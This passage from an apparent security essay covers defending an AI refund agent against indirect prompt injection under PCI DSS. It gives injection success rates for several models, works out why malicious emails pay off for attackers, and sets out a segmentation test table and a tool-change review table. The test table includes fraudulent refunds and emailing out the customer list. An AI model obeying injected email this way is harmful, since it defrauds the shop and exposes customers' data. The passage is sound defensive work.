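Newer models resist injection much better than the ones in those experiments. OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). That leaves a 2.87% shortfall against indirect attacks, the kind a stranger's email would carry.

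Other figures from this year vary widely. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German IT company ctsd, gives failure rates against indirect attacks of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 4.8% for Claude Opus 5. On the Gray Swan test, Opus 5's rate was 2.0%, even with 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5 on the same test. A model's results evidently depend on the attacks used, so these numbers are a poor way to rank companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, including GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

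If each malicious email to the shop had a 2.87% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would pass 50% at 24 emails and 90% at 80. With refunds of up to $50, each email would earn the attacker up to $1.44 on average. Sending an email costs almost nothing, so the attack would be profitable even though nearly all the emails would fail.

Real attempts probably aren't independent. Repeating an email that has failed may be pointless, but an attacker who changes the email after each failure may do better on later attempts. Success against one shop also makes success against others more likely, because an email that works on one agent may work on every agent with the same model and similar tools.

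A better model lowers the rate, but the shop still doesn't know the most it could lose. The daily limit on refunds sets that maximum, provided the limit works.

### A segmentation test for an agent

The card standard has no test specifically for agents, but its segmentation test can be adapted for them. The tester assumes that an attacker has taken over the model and checks what the remaining controls prevent.

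The tester takes the model's place, leaving the agent's machine, credentials, tools and request-checking software unchanged. The tester receives everything the agent would receive and writes the tool requests, by hand or with a script, in any order and with any arguments. This has the same effect as a prompt injection that always works.

Suppose the online shop's refund service takes only an order number, requires an employee's approval for refunds above $50, and pays no more than $1,000 a day without approval. The tester could try the following.

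| What the tester does in the agent's place | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Scans the ports on the shop's other machines | Only the services the agent needs answer |
| Sends the refund service a sentence, a card number or a database command | The service rejects each one |
| Tries the agent's credentials on the login server and the payment database | Both refuse |
| Requests hundreds of $50 refunds, many at the same moment | Payments stop at $1,000 |
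| Gets approval for one order, then substitutes another | The service asks for approval again |
| Emails the customer list to an outside address | The message does not leave |

The test includes simultaneous requests to catch a common programming mistake. If the service checks the day's total before each payment but updates it only afterwards, several requests can pass the check before any of them is added to the total.

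The shop would probably fail the last test. Narrowing the refund service protected card data and limited fraudulent refunds, but it didn't restrict outgoing email. Allowing the agent to write only to the customer who contacted it wouldn't be enough, because that customer may be the attacker. The shop would also have to let the agent read only that customer's records while it handles her message.

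Any other model in the system that reads untrusted text needs the same treatment. In CaMeL, the tester would choose the isolated model's answers, within the permitted format, and see what the planned program did with them. The tester would leave the planning model alone only after confirming that no untrusted text can reach it.

Human approval is harder to test because people don't behave the same way every time. The shop would have to mix false refund requests with real ones, without warning the employees, and measure how many they caught. If employees tire during a shift, testing them with only a few requests at the start would overstate how many they catch.

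A shop that pays for such a test can also use the method of Rahaman and colleagues. Before the test, it could plant a known security hole in a copy of the system, such as a tool that returns a full card number. If the tester misses the hole, a clean report on everything else is only weak evidence that the rest of the system is secure.

Attacking the model is still useful because the results show how often the other controls will be needed. But those results apply only to the model and attacks tested. The shop can replace the model without repeating the segmentation test, because that test doesn't depend on the model refusing anything.

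### When the tools change

A shop usually plans and approves a new server or firewall rule before adding it, but an agent can gain a tool with much less planning and approval. Under the Model Context Protocol, the agent gets its list of tools from a server, so whoever runs that server can add a tool without anyone at the shop changing any code.

Suppose the shop confirms its scope on 1 January, with four of its eight components in scope. On 1 February, a developer connects the agent to a tool that looks up failed payments, and the tool's replies include full card numbers. The agent becomes part of the CDE and the systems that feed it come back into scope, as happened when the refund service returned card numbers. If the shop waited for its next annual confirmation, its documents would be wrong for 11 months.

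PCI DSS requires merchants to confirm their scope after a significant change. PCI SSC's list of changes that a merchant must consider includes any change to the flow of card data or to the scope itself. But somebody has to examine a new tool to discover that it changes the scope, and the developer may see only a convenient way to answer customers' questions.

Tying the review to events that software can detect would be safer. The table gives a reasonable set of such events for an agent. It extends the Council's list, which doesn't mention agents.

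| Change | Review the scope? | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool, or new data in an existing tool's replies | Yes | Everything the tool can reach or return |
| New or broader credentials | Yes | Where the credentials work |
| A new source of text, such as a shared folder or saved memory | Yes | Who can write to it, and what the agent can do after reading it |
| A connection to another agent | Yes | Both agents, with the tester in control of both |
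| A different cap, input format or approval threshold | Yes, if the shop relied on the old one to exclude a system | The changed control |
| A new model from the same company | No, if nothing else changes | Resistance to injection |
| A different company running the model | Yes, because it will receive the agent's context | What data the company receives |

Requirement 11.5.2 of the standard would help, because it calls for software that compares critical files at least once a week and alerts staff to unauthorised changes. The merchant decides which files of its own applications are critical, so the shop could include the agent's list of tools, with a description of what each accepts and returns.

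A weekly comparison could still leave a dangerous tool in use for several days. To prevent this, the shop can have the software around the agent refuse any tool that isn't on an approved list or whose description has changed since it was approved. This check misses a tool that keeps its description but starts returning different data, so the software should also check replies against the approved format.

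Some agents search a catalogue for tools while they work. The Council judges cloud functions by what their settings allow, and the same reasoning would put every tool the agent is permitted to load in scope. If the catalogue has twenty tools, the shop can examine them all in advance. But if the agent may install anything it finds on the internet, the shop cannot list every tool, and a tester cannot check what the agent will be able to do later.
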